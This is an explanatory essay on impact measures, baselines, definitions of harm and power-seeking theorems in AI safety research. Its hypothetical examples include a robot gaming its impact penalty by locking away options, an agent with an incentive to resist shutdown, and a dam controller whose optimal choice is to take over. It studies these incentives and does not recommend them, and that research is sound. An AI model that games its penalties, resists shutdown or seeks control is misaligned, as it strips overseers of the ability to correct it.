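In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (a July 2020 post), Armstrong describes a robot that earns a reward for reaching a blue button eight squares away. The penalty uses the stepwise baseline and attainable utility, with reaching a red button as the only auxiliary goal. The robot has no reason to press the red button, but its route starts seven squares from it, passes within three squares at the halfway point, and ends seven squares away again.

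Suppose the red button is worth 1, γ is 0.9 and the penalty has a weight of 1. The attainable utility at n squares from the button is 0.9ⁿ. The first four moves raise it from 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.478 to 0.9³ = 0.729, and the last four lower it to 0.478 again. The penalty counts both rises and falls, so the total penalty for the walk is 2 × (0.729 − 0.478) ≈ 0.50.

If the robot can lock itself out of moving south, towards the red button, for the next 12 turns, it has an incentive to do so. Locking takes no time. With the lock on, the fastest way to the red button is to wait directly north of it until the lock expires and then walk three squares, which takes 15 turns. Locking therefore incurs a penalty of 0.478 − 0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.27. The walk to the blue button then adds no penalty, because the lock delays the robot equally whether it moves or stands still. Locking reduces the total penalty by about 0.23, so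 the robot would give up as much as 0.23 in reward to use the lock. These calculations leave the penalties undiscounted, as Armstrong's do. Discounting them reduces the penalty for the unlocked walk to about 0.36, which is still higher than the penalty for locking.

The post's title refers to the inaction and initial-state baselines, but its opening and worked case are about stepwise inaction. A brief argument at the end extends the result to the other two. Under both of those, the imaginary robot stays at its starting point, seven squares from the red button, so the real robot incurs a penalty whenever it is closer than that. It would give up a little reward to make sure it could not reach the button in fewer than seven turns.

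Switching between these baselines therefore doesn't fix the problem, which comes from the deviation measure. Attainable utility depends on what the robot could do, so the robot can lower its penalty by giving up options it never meant to use. A penalty that depended only on the state of the world, such as the number of broken vases, would give it no reason to buy the lock. A commenter on the post added that buying the lock could even be desirable if it meant the agent gained power in one narrow respect instead of in general.

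### When doing nothing is a disaster

The stepwise baseline can give an agent an incentive to cause harm when inaction is dangerous. Suppose an agent is driving a car on a winding road, and its no-op holds the steering wheel still. At every bend, the car crashes in the baseline, so staying on the road counts as a large deviation. An agent that is penalized for all deviations is therefore penalized again at each bend, and if the penalty weight is large enough, it will choose to crash. Starting the comparison earlier does not help if someone switched the agent on while the car was already moving.

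Lindner and colleagues point out that neither inaction baseline always represents a safe policy. *SafeLife 1.0* likewise warns that the stepwise baseline may push agents towards inaction "precisely when safety demands that they act". The dam controller had the same problem with the idle baseline, where a heavy penalty made it wait for the flood.

A designer could replace the no-op with a policy that is safe for the task. For example, the car might stay in its lane and slow down, and the dam might open its gate when the water reaches a certain level. This works if somebody already knows a safe policy, which is more likely for a car or a dam than for a general-purpose assistant.

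In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggested training a "dumber" policy and comparing the agent with it at each step. The weaker policy would represent what normally happens, and the agent would improve on it without straying too far. But the weaker policy's faults would also become part of the baseline, so if it ran red lights, the agent would again face no penalty for running them.

Turner also likes the idea of using the world's current state as the baseline, but sees a serious drawback. An agent that is running now and could avoid shutdown would lose a great deal of attainable utility by letting people turn it off, so it would have a strong incentive to resist.

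Another candidate baseline is what people expected the agent to do. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that people have this comparison in mind when they call something impactful, with traffic as his example. Under the stepwise baseline, other drivers have an enormous impact on you just by staying awake, because if they did nothing they would crash and block your way. If the baseline is that they never left home, they affect you by keeping you from speeding down an empty road. People expect other drivers to drive normally, so under the expectation baseline normal driving has almost no impact and falling asleep at the wheel has a large one.

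But expectations are hard to put into code. They differ from person to person, and someone may be surprised by an event yet feel they should have seen it coming. Shah agreed there is no clear way to implement the idea, and did not offer it as a means of preventing catastrophes.

Some current designs still use inaction as the baseline. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI that estimates probabilities and is meant to have no goals. Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail estimates how much the answer would raise the log-odds of specified harms compared with giving no answer. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the system withholds the answer, which can trigger a safe fallback policy.

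The fallback matters because the comparison alone gives little information about how dangerous silence is. Suppose someone asks such a system whether to open the dam's gate, and silence would leave the town with a 90% chance of flooding. An answer that also left the chance at 90% would not raise the log-odds, so it would pass the check. With a separate fallback, the designers can measure harm against silence without assuming that silence is safe.

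### What happens by default and what ought to happen

Many of these disputes arise because a baseline can describe either what would happen without the agent's action or what the agent ought to do. A commenter on Krakovna's post, adamShimi, asked whether an impact measure should also evaluate the baseline, so that the agent departs from a default in which a pedestrian dies but is penalized for departing from a good one.

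Krakovna replied that the baseline is only meant to describe what happens by default. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input for each environment, and impact measures are designed to work without it.

The commenter maintained that killing someone by doing nothing feels different from sparing someone by doing nothing. Krakovna answered that the word "killing" already implies responsibility. She compared doing nothing to never deploying the agent. If someone dies while the agent is still in its box, she argued, that death is not part of the agent's impact.

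The comparison works for an agent whose absence changes nothing else. It fails for the dam, because without the controller a human operator would have been on shift. It also fails for the car approaching the red light, because an undeployed car would not be heading towards a pedestrian. In both cases, even if the baseline is purely descriptive, one still has to choose between two descriptions.

A descriptive baseline also needs a second standard for whether the agent did its job. Krakovna uses the task reward for this, which works as long as the reward outweighs the penalty for acting.

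### The same choice in definitions of harm

Philosophers and computer scientists who define harm cannot rely on a task reward to answer the second question, because calling something harmful is usually a step towards blaming someone for it. Two definitions published in 2022 treat the default differently.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare an action with a default action. The harm is

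E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

where U(actual) is the affected person's utility after what the agent did, and U(default) is the utility she would have had after the default action. The maximum ensures that cases in which she gained do not cancel out cases in which she lost.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a survival rate of 80%. With no treatment as the default, the first does no harm, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. The second has a harm of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, because half of the 20% it kills would have recovered without it. The survival rates alone are compatible with any harm from 0 to 0.2 for the second treatment, so calculating the harm requires a causal model of who would have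 survived without treatment.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) instead compare a person's actual situation with a default level of well-being, called the default utility. An action harms the person if her outcome is worse than the default utility and the action, rather than some alternative, caused that outcome rather than a better one. The harm is *strict* if, in addition, the alternative would not have led to something even worse.

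Both definitions apply to a dam controller that waits while the town floods. Let a dry town have utility 1 and a flooded town utility 0. Assume also that the weather does not depend on who is in charge, so the human operator would have saved the town by opening the gate and lost it by waiting.

| Definition | Default | Harm from waiting, once the town has flooded |
|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | The controller waits | 0 |
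| Richens and colleagues | The controller opens the gate | 1 |
| Richens and colleagues | The human operator is on shift | 0.8 |
| Beckers and colleagues | Utility 0 | No harm |
| Beckers and colleagues | Any utility above 0 | Strict harm |

Under either definition, whether the controller is at fault depends on the chosen default. Choosing a default action means deciding what one could expect of the controller, while choosing a default utility means deciding what the town could expect for itself.

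Both papers accept this dependence. Richens and colleagues describe a doctor who fails to give the standard treatment and a passing bystander who gives none. The patient dies in both cases. They take treatment as the default for the doctor, who therefore did harm, and no treatment as the default for the bystander, who only failed to help. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point about a diner who leaves no tip. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, the default utility includes a tip, so the diner harms the waiter. In much of Europe the default doesn't include a tip, so the diner does no harm.

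They also describe a dispute much like the one about the dam. A hospital uses an AI system that reads brain scans more accurately overall than doctors. The system misses an operable tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. The family compares the death with what a human reader would have done, while the hospital wants to compare it only with what could have happened under its policy of using the system. The definition does not settle who is right, but it shows that the family and the hospital disagree about the default.

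Beckers and colleagues object that if harm is measured against a default action, the default itself can never count as harmful. If a doctor follows the guidelines and gives a drug that causes a rare and severe allergic reaction, the drug surely harmed the patient. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is a point of comparison and need not be the approved action. Any action trivially does no harm compared with itself, so anyone who wants to know what the drug did should compare it with no drug.

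That defence works, but the definition then no longer specifies which default to use. In the case of the doctor and the bystander, the default depends on duty, so choosing it requires a judgement about what ought to happen, even though the formula contains no such judgement.

Richens and colleagues in turn object that a default utility cannot distinguish between people with different duties. In their example, Eve robs Bob, and Alice could have deterred Eve by giving Bob a golf club, although she had no duty to. The robbery counts as harm only if the default utility is higher than Bob's utility after it. But then Alice's decision to keep her club also counts as harm. At the dam, suppose a saboteur causes the flood and a hiker sees an emergency lever that would have saved the town but doesn't pull it. If the default utility is high enough for the sabotage to count as harm, the hiker's inaction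 does too. With default actions, one can use a different default for each person.

This objection is strong when the purpose is to decide who did wrong. A default utility fits better for judging whether the town got what it was owed, because nobody has to specify what a novel machine would normally do.

The list of alternatives also matters. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a self-driving car will hit a stationary car within 8 seconds. It is designed to give its driver, Bob, 10 seconds to take over, which is too long, so it steers into a safety fence and injures him slightly. If the only alternative was to do nothing, the car harmed Bob but did not strictly harm him, because doing nothing would have injured him more. Bob says he could have steered clear if the car had alerted him. If he is right, and alerting him counts as an option, the harm is strict, even though the default utility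 is the same.

### Objectivity, safety and usefulness

More broadly, Shah thinks it is hard for an impact measure to be objective (independent of human values), rule out every catastrophe, and still let the AI do useful work. In his view, researchers have aimed at the first two goals and said little about the third. As a weak test, he asked for a measure that by itself rules out human extinction and still permits most of what people already use AI for. He doubted that a measure with no information about values could pass. If people had prized human superiority at board games above almost everything, a program that beat the world's best Go players would have been a catastrophe.

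Turner replied that human goals are not like that, because a catastrophe destroys people's ability to pursue many different goals, while after losing a game of Go they can still pursue nearly all of them and can still switch the program off. Wei Dai, another participant in the discussion, answered that some human goals are like that, such as never causing a single instance of extreme suffering. Turner doubted that people's goals are so absolute, and said the measure was meant to keep bad events recoverable rather than to prevent each one.

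In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner treated stopping an AI from seizing power and preventing ordinary side effects as separate goals. He expected the first to be possible without telling the AI what people value. A complete solution to the second would need that information, for instance to decide whether running over two pigeons is worse than running over ten cats. Distant side effects are also difficult, because a vase that breaks on the other side of the planet doesn't change what the agent can attain.

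Krakovna also wanted to use as little information about values as possible, but thought designers probably could not avoid it entirely. She suggested that an agent might learn some of it from how people have arranged the world, and use it to give some states more weight than others. Koen Holtman, who works on safety measures of this kind, replied that even an instruction to stay close to the existing world contains a lot of information about human preferences, because people have shaped it to suit themselves.

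If Turner's division is right, the objection is strongest against using impact measures to prevent everyday side effects. How well they can limit power depends largely on whether a designer can measure an agent's ability to pursue goals in general without first deciding which goals count.

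## How does the assumed distribution over goals shape power-seeking theorems?

Measuring an agent's ability to pursue goals in general requires deciding how much each goal counts. Turner and colleagues faced this choice in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which contains one of several power-seeking theorems that Tarsney lists. Bostrom and others had argued that highly intelligent agents would seek power whatever their final goals, because power helps with almost any goal. Critics replied that this argument projects human instincts onto machines. Turner and colleagues therefore asked what optimal policies usually do in a given environment, without assuming human-like motives.

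"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if an environment has certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many environments in which someone can shut the agent down have these symmetries. "Most" has a technical meaning here that comes from how the paper handles the distribution over goals.

### Optimality probability and POWER

Their model is a Markov decision process without a reward function. In their main example, an agent can go left, go right, or go straight to a state called End, where nothing more happens. On the left are two states, L and L′. The agent can stay at L or move to L′, but from L′ it must return to L on the next step. On the right are R and R′, and the agent can stay at either.

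A *visit distribution* lists how often a policy visits each state, with a visit at step t counting as γᵗ. If the agent starts at R, moves to R′ and stays there, it makes 1 visit to R and γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ) visits to R′. At γ = 0.9, these are 1 and 9. The policy's value is the sum of each state's count times its reward. The visit distributions available from a state therefore describe all of the agent's options there before a reward function is chosen.

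Now let D be a distribution over reward functions. The *optimality probability* of an action is the probability that some optimal policy takes it when the reward function comes from D. It counts how often an action is best. POWER instead averages how well the agent can do:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward of state s, V*(s, γ) is the optimal value for the same reward function, and E is the average over D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot affect that reward. Multiplying by 1 − γ turns a discounted total into an average per step, which stays finite as γ approaches 1. Dividing by γ corrects for the remaining rewards starting one step late.

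Suppose every state has an independent reward, uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. From End, the agent can only collect End's reward forever, which averages 1/2, so POWER is 1/2. From R, it can pick whichever of R and R′ has the higher reward and stay there. The higher of two such rewards averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3.

L comes in between. On odd-numbered steps the agent can be at the better of L and L′, which averages 2/3. On even-numbered steps it has to be at L, which averages 1/2. Weighting the steps by the discount gives

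POWER(L, γ) = (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ)

which is about 0.59 at γ = 0.9.

This sensible-looking ranking depends on D, since End ranks highest if D puts all the reward there. Optimality probability is just as sensitive to D, since an agent rewarded only for the first state on the left will certainly go left. Turner and colleagues therefore ask in what sense End has less POWER than R.

### Permuting the rewards

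One way to avoid relying on a single distribution over goals is to take any distribution and consider every version of it that results from permuting the rewards among the states. These versions form the distribution's *orbit*. For example, if a distribution puts a reward of 1 on the state End and nothing elsewhere, its orbit has one member for each state, with all the reward on that state.

They then say that R has more POWER than End for *most* distributions if, in every orbit, at least as many members favour R as favour End. Ties don't count. In the orbit just described, the member that rewards End favours End, and the two that reward R and R′ favour R. The others are ties because the agent cannot reach the rewarded state from either position. R is therefore favoured by two members to one, even though the original distribution favoured End.

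Nobody could check every orbit by hand, so the proof uses a symmetry. For L and R, it goes as follows.

1. From L, the agent can stay put, or alternate between L and L′. If L swaps names with R, and L′ with R′, these options become staying at R, or alternating between R and R′. Both are available from R, so the options at R contain a *copy* of the options at L.
2. Take any distribution under which L has more POWER than R, and make the same swap in its rewards.
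3. After the swap, an agent at R can copy whatever it would have done at L and collect the same rewards. R now has at least as much POWER as L had before. For the same reason, L now has at most as much as R had before. So R now has more POWER than L.
4. Making the swap twice restores the original distribution, so two different distributions never turn into the same one. Every member of an orbit that favours L is therefore paired with a different member that favours R, and L can never win the count.

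This only shows that R wins or draws. But R also lets the agent move to R′ and stay there, an option with no counterpart on the left. For some reward functions that option is best, so R wins in at least one orbit.

A similar argument applies to actions. Whenever a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards makes going right strictly better, so going right is optimal for most reward functions.

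If the rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them does not change the distribution. The orbit has only one member, so the inequality must hold for that distribution. This is why the uniform example gave the expected ranking.

"Most" therefore refers to the permutations within each orbit, each counted once, and not to the goals that designers are likely to choose. The theorem also applies to a single known reward function, but it then describes only the function's orbit, and the function itself may be an exception. Comparisons also hold only in pairs. End ranks below L under most distributions, and L ranks below R under most distributions, but these need not be the same distributions.

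*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) contrasts this equal count with the more usual case, in which someone has credences about which reward functions are likely, and therefore about which action is optimal. Those credences may give a very different answer. Turner and colleagues accept that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward. It is a separate question whether equal counting is still a sound default for real systems.

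### The discount rate

The argument about L and R works at every discount rate, but only if each option on the left has a counterpart on the right that visits the corresponding states at the same steps. One extra step of delay on one side can break this match, and so can irregular random events.

The requirement is much easier to meet if the agent maximises its average reward per step over an endless future. Only the share of time it eventually spends in each state affects this average, so the states it passes through on the way don't matter. From L, it can spend all its time at L, or half at L and half at L′. Turner and colleagues prove that if one set of these long-run patterns contains a copy of another, and the two sets share no states with the other patterns that matter, average-reward agents tend to end up in the larger set.

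For any one state where the agent could settle, most reward functions therefore make it optimal to settle elsewhere, if that is possible. The agent may still pass through that state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room even if it tends not to idle there forever. But if the agent can never leave shutdown, it must avoid shutdown altogether to settle elsewhere. In Pac-Man, moving towards a nearby ghost leads to one "game over" state, while moving away leaves thousands of long-run patterns available. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to avoid the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

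None of this applies to an agent that cares only about the next state (γ = 0). If rewards are independent and identically distributed, going left and going right are equally likely to be optimal for this agent, because each leads to one next state and the options beyond it don't matter. POWER is continuous in γ, so an action that leads to strictly more POWER at γ = 1 also does so at discount rates close enough to 1. Turner and colleagues left the corresponding result for optimality probability to future work.

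The discount rate γ can also reverse the ranking of actions by POWER. In one environment in Turner's *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), moving down leads to more POWER when γ is near 0, because POWER then depends on how many states the agent can reach in one step. Moving up leads to more when γ is near 1, because POWER then depends on where the agent can eventually settle.

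At γ = 1, no action can increase the agent's POWER in expectation, because the agent can already do anything it could do after moving, by moving first, and delay is not penalized. If the agent can stay where it is, staying seeks as much POWER as any other action. In this limit, one action seeks more POWER than another only if it gives up less of it.

### Agents that do not optimise

Real AI systems rarely follow optimal policies, so a theorem about optimal policies might not apply to them. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimality. It also replaces the distribution over goals with a *parameter*, any setting that affects what a decision rule chooses. A parameter could be a utility function, the reward function that designers give to a training process, or a number from 1 to 6. The orbit of a parameter is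 again the set of its permutations.

A decision rule is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if permuting its parameter can make it favour B instead of A. It is n-retargetable if every parameter setting that favours A has n permuted versions that favour B, and no two settings that favour A share any of these versions. The earlier proof matched each setting that favours the smaller set with one that favours the larger set. Here each setting that favours A is matched with n that favour B, so in every orbit at least n times as many settings favour B as favour A.

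The main illustration is a simplified Pac-Man game with three outcomes: dying to the ghost, eating a cherry, and eating an apple. The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways.

| Decision rule | Favours fruit | Tie | Favours the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the highest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose the lowest utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Choose at random, with odds that rise exponentially with utility | 4 | 0 | 2 |
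| Choose at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose at random, ignoring utility | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose the ghost | 0 | 0 | 6 |

An agent that tries to do as badly as possible avoids the ghost as often as one that tries to do well, because two of the three outcomes are fruit. The tendency comes from the number of outcomes on each side, not from competence or any wish to survive. Only the rule that always chooses the ghost is not retargetable. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same pattern holds for every rule that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. If the larger set contains 500 separate copies of the smaller one, the goals that favor the larger set outnumber those that favor the smaller by at least 500 to 1.

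The theorems still count all permutations equally, and they also depend on a choice of what to permute. Turner and Tadepalli show this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game with five possible actions. Suppose the agent will die unless it starts by climbing down a ladder. If the parameter attaches rewards to actions, most settings favour one of the four fatal actions. If it attaches rewards to what the agent sees much later, most settings favour the ladder, because survival leads to far more possibilities. Whether the agent "tends" to survive therefore depends on what the permuted rewards are attached to, even though the game is the same.

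Turner and Tadepalli argue that outcomes matter more than actions in practice, because a useful training method must be able to produce agents for many different tasks. They also expect better methods to be more retargetable. DQN, an older algorithm, never learns to leave the first room of the game, so rearranging the rewards for collecting items cannot send its agent elsewhere. Suppose another algorithm can explore three more rooms and find a sword there, while the first room contains only a key. If its agent stays in the first room, the reward for keys must be higher than for swords. Swapping these rewards makes the agent leave to get the sword.

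From their theorem, Turner and Tadepalli conclude that sufficiently advanced training will tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. This conclusion also requires that different reward settings give trained agents different goals, an assumption they call speculation. They add that the results are less worrying if an AI shares human interests, or if its training is retargetable only over immediate actions.

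### When the action with more POWER is the wrong one

Turner shows that optimal policies do not always seek POWER, even though POWER is an average of optimal values. In one small environment with independent, uniform rewards, going north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 but is optimal with probability only 1/3, while going north-east leads to a state with a POWER of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3.

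The figures correspond to the best of three rewards and the best of two. Going north lets the agent settle in any of three states, while going north-east lets it reach only two of them, but sooner. Going north is therefore better only when the state it alone can reach has the highest reward, which happens a third of the time. Otherwise, it only delays the agent. The calculation takes the limit as γ approaches 1, where a short delay barely reduces the return but still breaks a tie.

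An action can lead to more POWER yet be less likely to be optimal, because POWER averages how much reward the agent can get across goals, whereas optimality probability only counts how often each action is optimal. Much higher reward under a few goals can raise POWER even if reward is slightly lower under most goals. In Turner's other counterexample, going right leads to more POWER at every discount rate above 0. But at γ = 0.12, with rewards drawn from a distribution that favours high values, going up is optimal with probability about 0.91.

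These examples don't meet the theorems' symmetry conditions, so they don't contradict the theorems. But they show that an agent won't necessarily move to the position with the highest POWER. Prediction is safer in a case that Turner and colleagues describe, where two actions lead to separate sets of long-run patterns and one set contains a copy of the other. Average-reward agents then tend to choose the action that leads to more POWER.

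POWER also assumes that the agent finds an optimal policy for every goal. Some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, but we wouldn't normally say that a ticket buyer has the power to win. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that uses the best policy the agent *knows* for each goal.

In one example, an agent can go to one of two branches. The first has two final states that are easy to find. The second has one that is easy to find and two that each require a single correct action out of an astronomically large number. With uniform rewards, ordinary POWER is 2/3 in the first branch and 3/4 in the second. A variant that accounts for the agent's knowledge gives 2/3 and 1/2 for an agent that has found only the easy states, so the ranking reverses. Both calculations use the same distribution over goals but make different assumptions about what the agent knows.

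### Scoring the dam

Suppose each of the dam controller's four outcomes is permanent, and their rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Taking over lets the controller pick the best of the four, for an average reward of 4/5. Opening the gate leads to one outcome, so its average reward is 1/2. Waiting leads to one of two outcomes, with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9 that the controller cannot influence, so its average reward is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1/2 = 1/2.

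If the only possible goal is a dry town, worth 1, and every other outcome is worth 0, each action's score is the best chance it gives of a dry town.

| Distribution over goals | POWER after waiting | POWER after opening the gate | POWER after taking over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, uniform rewards | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Only a dry town matters | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

A uniform distribution over goals distinguishes the takeover from the other actions, but it gives saving the town and letting it flood the same score, because goals that favor a flooded town get as much weight as goals that favor a dry one. If the distribution includes only the goal of keeping the town dry, those two actions get different scores, but taking over has no advantage over opening the gate.

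Permuting the dry-town goal gives an orbit of four goals, each rewarding a different outcome. Taking over scores 1 under all four. Opening the gate scores 1 under the dry-town goal and 0 under the other three. Taking over therefore has more POWER under three goals and ties under the dry-town goal, which is the one the townspeople would want the controller to have. This result satisfies the definition of "most".

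This comparison doesn't really need the symmetry argument, since a controller that has taken over can still do everything that opening the gate would have done. Suppose instead that taking over breaks the gate, so the controller can then produce any outcome except a dry town. Neither action now includes the other's options. With uniform rewards, taking over still has more POWER, 3/4 compared with 1/2. Four different utilities can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Taking over is better in 18 of them, and opening the gate is better in the six that rank a dry town first. These counts stay the same even if the designers trained the controller to keep the town dry.

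Someone who is fairly sure of the controller's goal can mix the two distributions. Turner proves that POWER under a mixture is the weighted average of POWER under each distribution. In the original example, let q be the probability that the rewards are uniform, and 1 − q the probability that only a dry town matters. Taking over then scores 1 − 0.2q and opening the gate scores 1 − 0.5q, so taking over leads by 0.3q. This lead falls from 0.3 at q = 1 to 0.03 at q = 0.1, although the controller can do the same things in both cases.

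Small errors in such probabilities have a limited effect. Turner shows that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, changing the distribution over goals cannot change a state's POWER by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. The same limit applies to optimality probability. But optimality probability can jump when the rewards change slightly. For example, if an agent's only reward is a tiny one for staying where it is, staying is optimal with probability 1. Moving that reward to a neighboring state drops the probability to 0 but hardly changes POWER.

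## Is a symmetric distribution over goals a good default for predicting AI systems?

The power-seeking theorems count every permutation of a goal equally. Anyone who uses these counts to predict an AI's behaviour is assuming a default distribution, in which those permutations are equally likely before we know anything about the AI's designers or training. Much of the argument over whether AI systems will seek power by default is about whether this distribution is sensible.

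### Ignorance about goals

Tarsney defines a *random agent* as one that maximises expected utility and draws its utility function from a distribution meeting three conditions. The distribution must be *symmetric*, meaning that every assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as any permutation of it. It must be *regular*, meaning that any range of utility functions with non-zero volume has non-zero probability. It must also give probability zero to utility functions that value all outcomes equally, because a system with such a function has no real goals.

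The justification for a symmetric distribution is that someone who knows nothing about an agent's final goals has no reason to rule out any goal or to expect the agent to prefer one outcome to another. Tarsney doesn't assume that utilities are independent or uniformly distributed, since ignorance alone would not justify either assumption.

He then looks for rankings of an agent's options that predict a random agent's choice under every such distribution. If one position offers every lottery that another offers and more, the random agent is more likely than not to choose it. If the smaller set of lotteries lies in the interior of the larger one, the agent chooses the larger set with probability 1, because whichever lottery it would pick from the smaller set, the larger set lets it move a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It would even accept a small enough risk of a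 bad outcome to reach the larger set.

Tarsney thinks these results partly support familiar claims about survival and information. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could have had that lottery by surviving and doing nothing. An agent that gets free information can always ignore it.

In practice, one set of options rarely contains another, so Tarsney also compares sets after relabelling their outcomes. If a relabelled copy of one set fits inside another, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, and strictly more likely if the copy lies in the larger set's interior. Otherwise, the extra lotteries may appeal only to agents that would have chosen the larger set anyway.

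### Options that power cannot rank

No complete ranking of options can predict what random agents choose. Tarsney's proof works for any number of outcomes above two, so the dam's four outcomes can illustrate it. Suppose the controller must choose between two control panels. Panel A lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Panel B lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

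An easily pleased controller assigns a utility of 1 to three outcomes and 0 to the fourth. Its expected utility is 1 from panel A and 5/6 from panel B, so it chooses A. A hard-to-please controller assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest. Its expected utility is 1/3 from A and 1/2 from B, so it chooses B. A distribution can be symmetric even if it contains only one of these two types, and adding a little random noise to the utilities makes it regular as well. Predicting the choice therefore requires information about where the controller's goals come from.

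An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a chance of *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can have a higher expected utility, whatever the agent's goal. Expected utility changes continuously with the available lotteries, so near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects his results to be more informative about an AI that could plausibly gain such control, unless the attempt has serious downsides or the agent's prospects are already very good. The results are less informative about an AI in a world like today's, where even the most powerful people have limited control and seeking power carries large risks.

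Absolute power in this sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. In Tarsney's example, some friends are ordering a pizza and each would go along with anyone else's suggestion, so each of them can get any pizza ordered. Conflict requires agents that want different things and won't defer to each other.

An AI might also dislike seeking power as such. Tarsney suggests that if we know nothing about an AI's goals, this aversion is no more likely than an attraction to power, so it need not remove the overall tendency to seek power. But this argument holds only without that knowledge, and designers who train an AI to avoid seeking power are trying to make the aversion more likely.

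### How strong are the tendencies?

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also starts with randomly drawn desires but reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He assumes that the agent's desires are equally well satisfied, on average, in every possible world, that the probabilities are symmetric around that average, and that learning how much the agent values some worlds reveals nothing about how much it values the others. Tarsney avoids this independence assumption.

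Gallow defines a world to include what the agent did as well as what resulted. Keeping the town dry by opening the gate and keeping it dry by taking over therefore lead to different worlds, which the controller may value differently. The worlds it can reach by taking over no longer include those it can reach by opening the gate, so Tarsney's results, which require that inclusion, don't apply.

Gallow proves that in any one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, each is equally likely to be the better one. A tendency to favour acts that leave less to chance appears only with three or more acts. An act that leads to one world for certain can have a very high or very low expected utility. When an act's probability is spread over many worlds, high and low values tend to cancel out, so it is less often the best. The effect can be small. In an example with three acts,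 the probabilities of being chosen are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Gallow also proves that with n acts, each has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of being chosen, or 25% when there are three.

When choices are made in several stages, an agent has two more tendencies. The first is to prefer acts that allow more choices later. If an agent is offered a different prize each day and the game ends when it takes one, it will probably wait on the first day, because the first prize has to beat all the later ones. The second is to keep its current desires. Suppose an agent can keep its desires and choose between a and b, or change them and then certainly choose a. If the values of the three possible worlds come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is best two-thirds of the time, because two of the three worlds are available only if it keeps them. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem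 for Instrumental Convergence*, dispute the second tendency and argue that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

In the dam example, how often taking over is best depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose all utilities are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. If only the four outcomes matter, taking over is always at least as good as the alternatives. It ties with opening the gate in the quarter of cases where a dry town is the favourite, and the controller then picks at random. If worlds include what the controller did, it has six plans: wait, open the gate, or take over and bring about one of the four outcomes. The five plans whose results are certain are equally likely to be best, and waiting is slightly less likely.

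| First action | Only the four outcomes matter | The controller's actions matter too |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0% | 14% |
| Open the gate | 12.5% | 17% |
| Take over | 87.5% | 69% |

Taking over remains the most likely action, because it leaves four further possibilities. But Gallow argues that a tendency towards more choices is not a tendency towards power or survival. He imagines an agent that can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. An agent that commits to a plan in advance is much more likely to play, because most possible plans begin with playing. Removing humanity might likewise leave an agent with fewer choices, since people keep forcing it to make decisions.

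Gallow also notes that an act can be more likely than its alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number between one and a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either. He concludes that these tendencies give at best weak support to the claim that a superintelligent AI would lead to catastrophe by default.

### Thorstad's objections to the theorems

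Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, considers whether the theorems support the stronger claim that many kinds of intelligent agent would pursue power far enough to permanently disempower humanity. Showing that power is useful does not establish this. Money is useful for most people's goals, but few people rob banks, because they care about other things too.

Thorstad begins with three theorems that Benson-Tilsen and Soares published in 2015. Their model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them. The first theorem is that an agent indifferent to a region loses nothing by draining it, as long as it gets back at least the resources it invests. The second is that the agent's best plan always extracts resources from the region if those resources would increase utility elsewhere. Thorstad finds both unsurprising, and gives the example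 that he doesn't care about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning.

The third theorem covers agents that do care about the region. They still extract its resources if they would gain more elsewhere than the most they could lose in the region. Thorstad replies that this threatens people only if the agent gives their region a low weight. The model takes the weights as given, and designers would presumably choose a high weight for people. By the same theorem, resources would then flow towards people's region.

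Thorstad next considers two results from Turner and colleagues. The first is that states with more options have more POWER under most distributions. He points out that an agent that most wants to be shut down can use this power to shut itself down, which disempowers nobody.

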